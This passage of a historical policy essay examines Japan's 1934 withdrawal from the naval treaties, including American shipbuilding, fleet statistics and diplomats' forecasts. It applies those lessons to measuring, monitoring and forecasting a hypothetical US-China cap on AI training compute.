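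That changed within four months. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 16 June 1933, President Roosevelt's main law against the Depression, let the government treat warships as public works. He allotted $238 million to them the same day. According to Andrade, the navy promptly ordered two carriers, three light cruisers, 20 destroyers and four submarines, and used recovery money to start a heavy cruiser that Congress had authorised earlier. A House committee reported that nearly 90 per cent of the money went on wages. American politicians therefore had a motive for the programme unrelated to Japan.

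The Vinson-Trammell Act of 27 March 1934 authorised the US Navy to build the rest of the fleet the treaties allowed: one carrier of 15,000 tons, 99,200 tons of destroyers and about 35,500 tons of submarines, or 102 ships in all. It set no timetable and provided no money, and its supporters expected the navy to finish most of the ships by 1942. The President could suspend new construction if the powers reached another arms agreement. The navy put the cost at $380 million, while Time reported $750 million to $1 billion. The higher figure may include the cost of aircraft, or of replacing the navy's other ships as they aged, which the act also allowed.

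| Date | Country | Programme | Cost | Lead time before the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1931 | Japan | 39 ships | ¥247 million | 3 years, 9 months |
| January 1933 | Japan | Plan for 15 ships | Not announced separately | About 23 months |
| 16 June 1933 | United States | 30 ships | $238 million | 561 days |
| July 1933 | Japan | Nine more ships in the plan | Not announced separately | About 17 months |
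| 27 March 1934 | United States | 102 ships authorised | $380 million (navy estimate) | 277 days |
| 1934 | Japan | 48 ships, including most of those in the 1933 plan | ¥432 million | Under a year |

### Three measures of the fleets

An observer could measure a naval buildup by the size of a country's existing fleet, the share of its treaty allowance it had used, or the ships it had under construction. The results depended heavily on whether the observer counted old ships. Naval officers called a ship "under-age" until it was old enough for the treaty to permit a replacement.

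The figures for 1930 come from Hansard (1931), the record of debates in the British Parliament, and cover ships of every age. The same parliamentary answer lists a maximum for 1936 of 1,139,200 tons for the United States and 714,120 for Japan. These are below the treaties' combined limits because the halt on new battleships kept each navy under its battleship allowance. The tonnages for 1932 come from a Senate table that Andrade reprints, and exclude battleships. Percentages and totals are calculated from these sources, and a dash marks where they have no comparable figure.

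| Date | Measure | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1930 | Fleet built, all ages (tons) | 1,204,457 | 1,252,898 | 807,052 |
| January 1930 | Fleet as a share of the 1936 maximum | 106% | 109% | 113% |
| February 1932 | Under-age fleet built (tons) | 360,570 | – | 379,483 |
| February 1932 | Share of allowance used | 55% | – | 85% |
| February 1932 | Under construction (tons) | 95,100 | – | 86,243 |
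| End of 1932 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines in commission | 173 | 243 | 198 |
| March 1934 | Under construction (ships) | 49 | – | – |
| March 1934 | Share of allowance covered by under-age ships built, begun or authorised | About 77% | – | Nearly 100% |
| End of 1936, as forecast in March 1934 | Under-age ships missing from the full allowance | 102 | 64 | 0 |

In 1930 all three navies had more tonnage than they could keep in 1936, so the first measure made the Americans look fully armed. But many of the 457 American ships were old. If we count only under-age ships and leave out battleships, Japan had 5 per cent more tonnage than the United States in February 1932, although the treaties allowed it about a third less.

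The 77 per cent for the United States in 1934 is an estimate based on the Vinson-Trammell Act, which was meant to cover all the tonnage the country still lacked. That came to about 150,000 tons, or 23 per cent of the American allowance outside battleships. The number of American ships under construction had risen from 16 to 49 in two years.

In March 1934 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would have its full treaty tonnage in every category by the end of 1936, but would be over 60,000 tons short of the new destroyers it could have had (Hansard, 1934). Britain was making up the difference with old destroyers. A year later he said this was deliberate, to keep a steady building programme (Hansard, *Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell's Statement*).

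### Why Japan's position would worsen inside the treaties

In February 1932 the United States could add 300,630 tons of under-age ships, not counting battleships, before reaching its treaty limits. Japan could add 68,567 tons, less than it already had under construction. If both countries had filled their allowances, Japan's tonnage would have gone from 105 to 68 per cent of the American figure without Japan losing a ship or either country breaking the treaties.

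The same gap affected the conference planned for 1935. Earlier naval conferences tended to base new limits on the ships each side already had. Andrade argues that Japan could have arrived with about as much under-age tonnage as the United States in every class except battleships, and used this to claim an equal ratio. Each American ship laid down after June 1933 weakened that claim.

Leaving the treaties would not have solved this problem by itself, because it would also have freed the United States to build without limits, and Japan could not expect to win an open race. Leaving made sense only if Japan expected the Americans not to use their shipyards fully, or if equality mattered more to Japan than the balance of ships. Japan had some reason to expect American restraint, because Congress had for years refused to build, and even the Vinson-Trammell Act aimed only at treaty strength.

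### Did American building drive Japan out?

The case that American shipbuilding contributed to Japan's exit rests on the order of events. Roosevelt allotted recovery money to naval construction in June 1933, and Japan enlarged its programme 24 days later, which Andrade thinks was a response. Ishikawa's secret plan to denounce the treaty followed in October. Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act nine months before Japan gave notice. When Japan walked out of the London conference in January 1936, a Japanese spokesman said that American "building to Treaty limits causes uneasiness in Japan", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936). By then he had an interest in blaming other countries for the breakdown, so his remark is weak evidence of why Japan had left the treaties.

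But Japan wanted better terms before the Americans began to build. Andrade reports signs from September 1931, just before the attack in Manchuria, that Japan would insist on a more favourable ratio and might claim equality. In November 1932, at the general disarmament conference in Geneva, Japan proposed ratios close to equality. By March 1933 the American embassy reported that Japan was intent on revision. Hoover was still in office for most of this period, and American building was at its lowest point in years. Japan announced the first half of its 1933 plan in January, five months before the recovery law.

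Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, goes further and argues that American restraint encouraged Japan. He quotes a historian who found that American building lagged behind Japan's from 1921 to 1938 and that holding back did not persuade Japan to do the same. This is good evidence against the idea that restraint alone would have kept Japan in the treaties. The change of June 1933 may still have had an effect, because a country may respond to a rival's sudden acceleration even while it is ahead of that rival.

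In September 1933 the British government complained that the new 10,000-ton American cruisers could start another race, and urged Washington to suspend them if Japan would do the same. The Americans refused. The American programme alarmed Britain as well as Japan, but Britain built larger cruisers of its own and stayed in the treaties.

American shipbuilding probably did not create Japan's wish for a higher ratio, but it may have affected how Japan pursued it. While Congress refused to pay for ships, the Japanese navy could hope to win better terms in 1935 because its fleet was already strong. The recovery law made that much less likely and gave the fleet faction an argument for leaving before the Americans caught up. A Japanese naval paper from 1932 showing that the navy planned to leave regardless of what Congress did would be strong evidence against this account. The published dates are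 consistent with the account, but they cannot show what the navy would have accepted if the Americans had not built.

Filling the treaty allowance was a poor warning sign by itself, since Britain and the United States also planned to fill theirs and neither gave notice of withdrawal. The difference between the American and Japanese unused allowances was more informative. About 34 months before Japan's notice, an attaché could have calculated it from the Senate table and seen that Japan's relative strength would fall if the Americans started building, though he would have had to guess when they would start.

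### How to measure an AI buildup

The London treaty made governments report each new warship, but neither the United States nor China has to declare its AI capacity. Any national total is therefore an outside estimate based on chip sales, factory output, data-centre construction and guesses about secret chip transfers. It also depends on definitions, such as whether the American total includes an American company's data centre in Malaysia.

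| AI measure | Naval counterpart | Evidence available to outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | Money voted for ships | Company accounts and public budgets | Prices change, and the money also buys land and buildings |
| Chip output | Ships launched each year | Sales figures and factory capacity | Does not show who uses the chips |
| Data-centre power | Shipyard capacity | Power lines, cooling equipment and planning records | Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity |
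| Combined speed of installed chips | Tonnage | Declarations and inspections | Measures what the chips could do, not what they did |

Errors in estimating the hidden parts can be large. Suppose a monitor knows that a country has a million advanced chips from domestic factories and legal imports. If the country has also smuggled in 50,000 to 300,000 and rents another 100,000 to 400,000 abroad, its total is between 1.15 million and 1.7 million. The top of that range is 48 per cent above the bottom, a gap equal to about seven months of growth if the country's stock of chips doubles every year.

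A consistent series is more useful for monitoring an agreement than a precise total. An estimate that misses the same share of chips every year will still show an acceleration. The estimate will mislead if the missing share grows, which is likely when one government tightens its controls and so gives the other side's companies more reason to hide their purchases.

### The chip rule of November 2026

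American controls on AI chips long applied to shipments but not to remote use. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in South-East Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

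The rule measures chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to chips totalling more than 12 million units. Separate sites count together if a network lets them work as a single pool. If a foreign data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the rule presumes the exporter knew who they were.

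Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or approved buyers. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The department will accept comments until 18 January, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so the details may change.

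The threshold of 12 million units is low. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would take 42 years to reach the hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations. They would also use too little electricity for satellites to identify reliably. The rule could therefore produce records of rented capacity long before that capacity was large enough to matter for the cap.

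Companies reacted before the rule arrived. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI firms were trying to reserve capacity at overseas data centres. A monitor who saw only the rental figures might have taken this for a sudden Chinese buildup, when much of it could have been future demand brought forward. This can happen before any new limit, including one that both governments negotiate.

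China may respond with trade measures. NDTV reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than the November rule by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst told CNA that this was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. A monitor should record such measures separately from any breach of an AI agreement, because the two countries have often had trade disputes while continuing to talk about AI.

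The rule also shows that pressure on an agreement can come from the department running it. The Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and it directed the writing of the rule with the National Security Council. This could help the talks, because the American negotiators know what controls are coming. It could also make Chinese officials less willing to believe that the dialogue and the controls are separate.

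### What compute leaves out

If better training methods halved the compute needed for an equally capable model every year, then after five years 10²⁷ operations would produce a model that would have needed 32 times as many at the start. The naval treaties had a similar problem, because engineers improved guns and engines without adding tonnage, but those gains were much smaller.

Inspectors counting chips would not notice this change. They could test finished models on the same private set of tasks every year and compare the results with the declared compute. If capability grew much faster than compute in one country, either its methods had improved or its declarations were wrong. To find out which, inspectors would need access to the developer's work, and a company with a better method has good commercial reasons to refuse.

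Rented chips cause a different error because a foreign customer can use hardware located in the host country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. It denies diverting any to China. At an assumed $35,000 each, $4.8 billion would buy about 137,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁷ operations in about 85 days if one developer could use them all together. A count by location would attribute the chips to Malaysia, whoever rented them.

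Malaysia may make this easier to track. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The disclosures would be more useful if they also named the largest customers, because chip counts alone cannot show which country's developers are training models there.

Smuggled chips are harder to count, because both buyer and seller want to hide them. Battleships were much easier to monitor, since they could not be resold through shell companies. American officials have reportedly placed hidden trackers in some chip shipments. The trackers can show that a particular shipment was diverted, but they can't show what share of all chips is diverted unless officials choose the shipments at random. Officials probably choose suspicious ones, so multiplying the diversion rate in tracked shipments by total sales would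 overestimate smuggling.

### The best substitute for tonnage

The combined processing performance of installed chips is the closest equivalent to tonnage. Monitors can use it to add up different types of chip, as navies used displacement to add up different types of ship, and American regulators already use a legal definition of it. China might object to a unit that the United States wrote for its own export controls, but the two governments could agree on another with the same purpose.

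Electrical power would be a good check on the number of chips a country declares. If a country declares 20,000 chips at a site that draws enough power for 100,000, inspectors have a reason to visit. Power use will never match the chip count exactly, because cooling systems differ and some sites run ordinary computing. Power is a poor basis for the limit, because a country could replace old chips with more efficient ones and gain a great deal of compute without using more electricity.

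Compute can also change much faster than a fleet. The American carrier *Ranger* took about three years to build, from 1931 to 1934. In February 1932 Japan was building ships equal to 23 per cent of its under-age fleet, excluding battleships. If those ships took three years, the fleet could grow by about 8 per cent a year, before subtracting retired ships. A stock of chips that doubles every year grows by 8 per cent in about six weeks.

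The difference affects how often a monitor needs new figures. Under the hypothetical agreement's quarterly declarations, a stock that doubles every year could grow by 19 per cent between reports. At the same assumed price, Megaspeed bought an average of 750 chips every four days. A monitor should also track sites under construction, new grid connections and large chip orders, which can appear before the chips are running. These are the nearest equivalent to a keel on a slipway, although a data centre with the right power supply could receive more chips without visible building work.

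The American position under an equal cap could come to resemble Japan's in 1932. If the largest American training run were already at the cap, the largest Chinese run were one-fifth that size, and Chinese runs tripled in size every year, China would reach the cap in about 18 months. The American lead in training compute would disappear two and a half years before the first deadline for notice, without either side breaking the agreement. An American government that wanted to keep its lead could tighten chip controls to slow China down, and Beijing could reasonably see the controls as denying it the equality the cap had promised.

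## What foreign governments saw, forecast and did

Foreign governments learned how much Japan was building by counting ships, but they relied on diplomats, attachés and newspapers to judge its intentions. Many of those reports survive with exact dates, so we can compare what people expected with what happened. By the summer of 1934 American and British officials had good reason to expect Japan to leave the Washington treaty, and by the end of October they knew it would. They were much worse at forecasting what Japan would do afterwards.

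### The League of Nations and the Amau statement

On 27 March 1933, 642 days before its naval notice, Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations over the League's criticism of its conduct in Manchuria. American diplomats in Geneva had evidence that this did not mean Japan was giving up on international agreements in general. Gibson and Wilson, in *The Acting Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Japan's delegation to the general disarmament conference was split over whether to leave that too. The army's representatives wanted to leave, or at most to keep junior officers there as observers, while the diplomats and naval officers wanted to stay.

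Japan's exit from the League was therefore a weak sign that it would leave the naval treaties. The exit came early, but the Japanese navy was still willing to negotiate, perhaps because it hoped for better terms.

The Amau statement of 17 April 1934 is harder to interpret. Amau Eiji, the Japanese foreign ministry's spokesman, told reporters that Japan objected to other countries' assistance to China. Eight days later Foreign Minister Hirota told the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, that Amau had spoken without his knowledge or approval. Hirota promised that Japan would fully observe the Nine-Power Treaty, the 1922 agreement to respect China's independence and keep its trade open to all. Grew thought Hirota was sincere, but told him that concrete evidence would impress Americans more than statements of policy. On 28 April Secretary of State Hull sent Grew a formal reply to deliver (*The Secretary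 of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, 1934).

According to Time, Amau was still speaking for the ministry in November, when he threatened that Japan would end the naval treaty. His April statement came 256 days before the notice, but it was about China, not ships. It mainly suggested that Hirota could not or would not control what his ministry said.

### What officials heard in 1934

In late January 1934, Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, expected Japan to claim the right to build freely if Britain and the United States refused to change the naval ratio, according to a telegram from Atherton, the American chargé d'affaires in London. MacDonald asked, "What then?" He wanted the two governments to begin secret talks soon, but they did not meet until 18 June.

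The table lists some of what Japanese officials said and observers reported that year. Most of the dates come from the Office of the Historian's catalogue. Navy Minister Osumi's speech appears in United Press Association's *JAPAN FEELS RESTRICTIONS*, and New Zealand's Southland Times carried the forecast by the Daily Herald, a London newspaper. The attaché's forecast comes from World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, which cites no source for it, but the catalogue does list a report he made on Japanese naval policy that day.

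| Date | Who | What they said or reported | Days before the notice | Good guide to the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | Osumi, to prefectural governors | Japan must use the coming conference to free itself from treaty restrictions | 234 | Yes, though he could have meant better terms |
| By 2 June | Ambassador Matsudaira, to the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon | Japan has made no official claim for a higher ratio | 210 | No |
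| 14 June | Grew | Japan's foreign ministry and navy disagree about what to do in ending the Washington treaty | 198 | Yes |
| 16 July | Daily Herald | Japan will demand parity, and will end the treaties if refused | 166 | Yes |
| 7 September | Fred Rogers, American naval attaché in Tokyo | Japan will demand equality and give notice before the end of the year | 113 | Yes |
| 11 September | Yoshida, a former vice foreign minister, to Grew | Japan will not necessarily be as rigid as its press suggests | 109 | No |
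| 25 September | Hirota, to the American embassy | The Washington treaty should lapse in 1936 | 95 | Yes |
| By 11 October | Admiral Yamamoto, passing through America | Japan intends to end the treaty | 79 | Yes |
| By 18 October | Matsudaira, to Simon | Nobody should take Yamamoto too literally | 72 | No |
| 29 October | Matsudaira, to the American delegation | Japan will definitely give notice before the end of the year | 61 | Yes |

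All three misleading statements came from diplomats or former diplomats, while the naval officers were blunter and were right. *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations (Davis)* records that Simon passed on to Davis Matsudaira's explanation that Japan would consider giving notice only if the talks failed. Eleven days later, Matsudaira himself told Davis that the decision was definite. Matsudaira may not have been lying, because the navy was making the policy and he was explaining it.

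Hirota's part is more puzzling. Trotter (1974), in *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934*, cites a Japanese memoir in which Hirota, asked about the treaties on 7 September, replied, "We must terminate them, no matter how much the powers agree to our proposals." Three days later he authorised Yoshida to reassure the British and American ambassadors. He may have meant both, if he wanted the treaties to end but was flexible about what replaced them. In his telegram about the visit, Grew recorded other grounds for hope. Yoshida said that the elder statesman Saionji had chosen Okada as prime minister to make the naval conference a success, and that Okada and Hirota largely agreed. But Yoshida also warned that "minorities have sometimes won out over majorities".

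On 25 September Hirota was clearer about ending the treaty and very hopeful about what would follow. Neville recorded that Hirota wanted smaller ships to replace the old battleships, and thought navies could then gradually shrink until each was only strong enough to defend its own coast. In October the Naval General Staff asked for a study of a battleship with 18.1-inch guns.

Hirota had said privately that Japan did not want a navy as large as the American one. Time reported that in London, Davis and MacDonald tried to get Yamamoto to promise that Japan would not build up to equality if it received it on paper. "Very sorry, but no," he replied. The navy's refusal to make this promise publicly was better evidence of Japan's plans than anything the foreign ministry had said.

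The Times of London wrote that the notice had been "universally foreseen", in a comment carried by the Greymouth Evening Star's *NAVAL TREATY* (1935), and Time magazine thought the same. Both were writing after the event, when it is easy to remember having expected it, but reports dated from about July 1934 onward support them. However, newspapers had also printed a rumour that Japan would accept a ratio of 5:4:4, and nobody kept a full list of forecasts, so we cannot calculate how often the press was right.

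### Grew's despatch of 27 December

Two days before the notice, Grew sent Washington a long assessment of Japan. It arrived on 16 January 1935, 18 days after the notice and too late to warn anyone that Japan would leave the treaty. Hull passed it to President Roosevelt on 22 January (*The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*). The assessment is useful for what Grew thought would happen next.

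Besides the plots against the government, Grew described a "swashbuckling" mood that military propaganda had largely created, and many officers' ambition to dominate China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies step by step. He recalled the Dutch minister in Tokyo warning that the Japanese navy could seize the American island of Guam at any moment. Grew thought this unlikely, but he pointed out that the attack in Manchuria might have looked just as senseless beforehand. He thought the armed forces could override the government and lead the country to ruin.

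Even so, Grew guessed that "Japan will under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". He believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the premise that the United States would never build up to its treaty limits, a premise encouraged by years of small American programmes, a vocal peace movement and the Depression. Once the American ships were finished, he expected Japan to see that the United States was serious and look for a compromise. Japan's leaders had stirred up the public to demand parity, but he thought they were skilled enough at propaganda to persuade it to accept a compromise.

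Grew's main reason was financial. The army and navy were due to take about 47 per cent (roughly 1,030 million yen) of the 1935–36 budget of 2,193 million yen. The national debt would reach an estimated 9,880 million yen in 1936, or 93 per cent of national income, but the income figure was for 1930, early in the Depression. Grew noted in a companion despatch that the Japanese felt they had since overcome the Depression, so the comparison probably exaggerated the burden.

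The embassy had leaned towards this view since mid-September, when it took a letter from Yoshida as a hint that the budget might decide Japan's naval policy. Grew was also recommending that the United States build up to the treaty limits and then keep the ratio "regardless of cost", and his forecast implied that this would work. That gave him less reason to look for flaws in the forecast, though it does not make the forecast dishonest.

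### Which assumption failed

Japan repeated its demand for a common upper limit at the London conference in December 1935 and walked out when the other powers refused. The treaty they signed without Japan in March 1936 did not limit total tonnage. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936) told Americans that he regretted the lack of such limits. By early 1937, according to a State Department telegram, Japan was the only major naval power still opposing a 14-inch limit on battleship guns.

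Grew was right that Japan could not afford to match the American fleet. In June 1935 Admiral Kobayashi told the American naval attaché that Japan could not possibly compete in a building race and did not want to. But it was wrong to assume that a navy unable to match its rival ton for ton would have to make a deal.

Japan could instead build fewer, more powerful ships and keep their details secret. In December 1936 the navy minister told party politicians that the new building programme sought a suitable fleet at the lowest cost, not equal numbers, and that publishing the plans would draw Japan into a costly competition. Grew reported this along with the view of naval attachés in Tokyo that Japan might build battleships of 50,000 tons. Such ships could make existing ones obsolete and give Japan "qualitative parity". The programme would cost about 130 million yen in the next fiscal year, or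 about 6 per cent of the 1935–36 budget. Later years might cost more, but spending at that level would not force Japan to compromise.

Grew also assumed that somebody in Tokyo would weigh the cost and have the power to act on that judgment. But in his own despatch he had described a civilian government that might be unable to restrain the armed forces.

Grew also misread his best comparison. After the Soviet Union strengthened its forces in the Far East, Japan shelved any idea of seizing Vladivostok, and Grew took this as proof that strength worked. But he added that the Japanese army wanted as much money as ever. By the same logic, a stronger American navy might have discouraged a Japanese attack without persuading Japan to build less.

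Grew's compromise would also probably have come years after the limits ended. The treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and Congress expected the navy to finish most of the ships in the Vinson-Trammell Act by 1942. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, so the forecast was never tested as Grew had worded it.

There was some reason to expect a compromise. On 28 December 1934, the day after Grew wrote, Yamamoto sounded out the American admiral William Standley in London about extending the limits on some types of ship. The American delegation thought he was acting on his own initiative. Others were also hopeful. The Times called a new treaty "by no means impossible", and Ambassador Saito said as he delivered the notice that he was "not at all anxious" about a naval race, according to the press report *FULL SECURITY*. As late as December 1936, the British ambassador in Tokyo believed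 that Japan would seek some kind of naval agreement the following year.

That same month he told Grew that, according to his government's information, Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Grew passed this to Washington. In 1942, more than five years after this accurate warning, American naval intelligence still credited the *Yamato* with 16-inch guns.

### The responses that governments considered

The simplest response was to build warships. The US Congress authorised a fleet at full treaty strength in March 1934, before most of the warnings in the table, so those later warnings cannot explain the decision. They could at most strengthen the case for funding the ships.

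An American senator recommended giving Japan naval parity to avoid a war, and Grew complained that the Japanese press spread such remarks as proof of American weakness. The British tried a narrower concession. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a summary of the London talks from November 1934, describes a treaty whose preamble would recognise every nation's equal sovereign rights, while its clauses kept the fleets at about their existing levels. Davis said it was hard to see why a smaller navy hurt Japan's prestige, since the United States had a smaller army than Japan.

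Some British ministers wanted a political understanding with Japan. Trotter finds that the government seriously considered a non-aggression pact, partly to check the Japanese navy's demands. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, wrote a memorandum on relations with Japan, then another with Simon for the Cabinet. Washington was suspicious. In May, after hearing that Britain and Japan were growing closer, it had told Davis to have a frank talk with Simon. In November Simon asked the Japanese about a pact, but Britain would not sign without the United States and wanted to know whether Japan would guarantee China's independence and open trade. The State Department told Davis to show no particular interest. It said any pact should include at least five powers, among them China, and should define aggression.

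Japan had made its own offer to the Americans in May, when Saito gave Hull a secret memorandum proposing a joint declaration of policy. Hull (1934) reported in another telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, that he had turned it down within two weeks.

The American government mostly refused to discuss new principles. On 17 November it told Davis that the talks did not cover a new kind of agreement, and on 12 December it declined to tell the British what it planned to build between 1937 and 1942. Roosevelt thought the talks worth continuing, until the end of the year if necessary, so that Japan would be blamed for ending the treaty. When Japan was about to give notice, Davis advised Hull in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* not to condemn Japan for something it had a legal right to do, and suggested waiting a few days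 before making a statement. Hull made his at once because Saito planned to release a long one.

### Whether the warning changed anything

The warning improved the diplomacy more than the outcome. On 18 June, British and American delegates agreed to recommend that neither country accept even a small increase in Japan's ratio without consulting the other first. They then spent a month arguing about Britain's wish for many more cruisers, and adjourned in July without a public statement. By the end of the year they were working more closely, which Grew considered the most valuable result of the talks. But they had not agreed on what to do if Japan started building without limits, although they had known for two months that it soon could.

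Foreign governments might have had a chance to help the treaty's remaining supporters in the summer of 1934. Grew reported on 14 June that the foreign ministry and the navy disagreed, and Japan settled its policy on 7 September, according to Trotter. The British offered Japan their preamble on equal rights on 8 November, 62 days after that decision. If they had offered it in July, when Okada took office, he and Hirota would have had a British offer to show the navy.

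The preamble would probably have failed. Osumi was already calling for freedom from the treaties in May, and Hirota's remark of 7 September suggests that concessions no longer mattered. But Britain and the United States would have given up almost nothing by offering it, since it left the size of the fleets unchanged. If minutes from Okada's cabinet showed that a minister had wanted such a formula, the missed chance would look more serious.

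In June 1935 Grew argued that steady American shipbuilding could instead help the moderates in the Japanese navy by disappointing the hard-liners. He reported that both camps wanted to put off serious negotiations. The moderates wanted time to win over younger officers, while the hard-liners hoped that Congress would refuse to fund the American programme or that peace campaigners would get it cut.

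Grew's argument was reasonable, but it came late. By the middle of December 1934, six months before he made it, Osumi had retired four admirals who had helped negotiate the London treaty or get the navy to accept it. Grew also misjudged some of the men who remained. He listed Yamamoto with the hard-liners, although Yamamoto had written in despair to his friend Hori about the treaty faction's fate. He counted Admiral Nagano among the moderates, but Nagano led the delegation that walked out of the London conference less than seven months later. An embassy that wants to help one side of a foreign argument needs to know who is on it, which was hard in Yamamoto's case because his official duties hid his opinion.

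### Recording forecasts about an AI agreement

Someone monitoring an AI agreement could learn from both Grew's good habits and his mistakes. He wrote his forecast down, dated it and named the premise behind it, so readers can find the error 90 years later. But he did not say how confident he was. He called his opinion "guesswork" in the same sentence as "under no circumstances", so readers cannot tell whether he put the chance of a race at 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

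The difference affects the forecast's score. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Japan's later building counts as a race, a forecast of 2 per cent scores 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36.

The monitor would also have to define the event in advance, in terms that leave no room for argument. People could still argue about whether Japan had invited a race, because its navy minister denied in 1936 that he was seeking equal numbers. A clearer test would be whether Japan laid down a ship above the old 35,000-ton limit within a year of the treaty's end, which it did in November 1937.

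For the hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations on training a model, the exit and its consequences need separate questions. The probabilities here are invented.

| Question | Forecast | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will either government give notice by the first deadline, at the end of the fourth year? | 10% | The written notice |
| If one does, will its developers start a training run above the cap within six months of the agreement's end? | 60% | Company announcements, new data centres, electricity use |
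| If one does, will the two governments sign a new limit before the agreement ends? | 20% | The published text |

The chance that a government both leaves and quickly exceeds the old cap is 10 per cent of 60 per cent, or 6 per cent. A monitor who recorded only forecasts of whether a government would leave could score well for accuracy and still leave officials as unprepared as they were in 1935.

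Governments leave agreements too rarely for departures alone to show whether a forecaster is accurate. The monitor should also forecast small events that happen every few months, such as whether a government will submit its data-centre declaration on time or whether a named official will still be in post. Twenty such questions a quarter would give 80 results a year.

Forecasters should write down their numbers before they see anyone else's. The embassy's counsellor, naval attaché and military attaché each read Grew's despatch separately and agreed with it completely. But they were reacting to their ambassador's finished text, so their agreement added little evidence. If each had written a forecast before reading it, they might have revealed a doubt, especially the naval attaché, whose office had correctly forecast the notice in September.

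Publishing a forecast that Beijing or Washington was about to leave an agreement could cause offence. The State Department had a similar concern in October 1934, when it warned its delegation against any press comment that might sound like a threat to Japan. The monitor could instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast's text, and release the text later. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the forecast after the event.

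## Whether the same signs preceded the end of other arms agreements

A forecaster estimating the probability that a government will leave an agreement needs to know how often warning signs come before an exit. Japan's departure cannot show this, because it is a single case and the list of signs came from it. More recent cases allow a test. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, New START expired, and in 2025 five European countries gave notice that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines.

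Several Japanese signs appeared before these endings too. Unfortunately, they also appeared in periods when rival governments went on to agree new limits.

### Scoring the cases

A sign counts only if outsiders could see it in the five years before the notice, the expiry or the new agreement. Each gets a "yes", a "partly" or a "no" under these rules:

- **Demands:** yes if an official who could commit the government publicly rejected the limits, or made staying depend on a change that another government had refused. Partly if a senior official objected but the government still accepted the principle.
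- **Violence:** yes if someone attacked a person for making or defending the agreement.
- **Removals:** yes if a government dismissed or sidelined officials who had worked for limits. Partly if they resigned, or lost their jobs through an election or general cuts.
- **Forbidden plans:** yes if a law or official policy called for something the agreement banned. Partly if a government only paid for research or equipment that the agreement allowed, or if an advisory body made the proposal.
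- **Buildup:** yes if a party to the dispute expanded the weapons in question or close substitutes for them. Partly if the main growth was in a rival's forces and the departing state was reacting to it, or if any breach of the limits was small.

| Case | Result | Demands | Violence | Removals | Forbidden plans | Buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington treaty | Notice, 1934 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
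| United States, ABM Treaty | Notice, 2001 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| United States, INF Treaty | Notice, 2019 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| United States and Russia, New START | Expiry, 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Five European states, landmine convention | Notices, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Geneva naval conference, 1927 | New treaty, 1930 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
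| Soviet–American talks, early 1980s | New treaty, 1987 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| United States and Russia, New START | Extension, 2021 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |

If each "yes" is worth two points and each "partly" is worth one, Japan scores 9 out of 10. The four modern agreements that ended score 7, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 5.25. The three cases in which limits survived score 4, 7 and 4, an average of 5. The total score therefore barely distinguishes the two groups.

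This comparison makes the signs look less reliable than they are, because the three cases in which an agreement survived were chosen from times when relations looked bad. Quiet years would have scored close to zero. The cases therefore show that false alarms occur, but not how often. Anyone scoring them today also knows how they ended, which could influence the borderline scores.

### Four modern endings

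President George W. Bush said on 1 May 2001 that the United States needed to move beyond the constraints of the ABM Treaty, 226 days before he gave notice of withdrawal. An earlier sign came in July 1999, when Congress made it national policy to build a missile defence of the whole country as soon as technology allowed, which the treaty forbade. But President Clinton signed that law and then tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty, so the law was compatible with renegotiating the treaty as well as leaving it. President Reagan had also proposed a national missile defence in 1983, and the treaty survived for almost two more decades.

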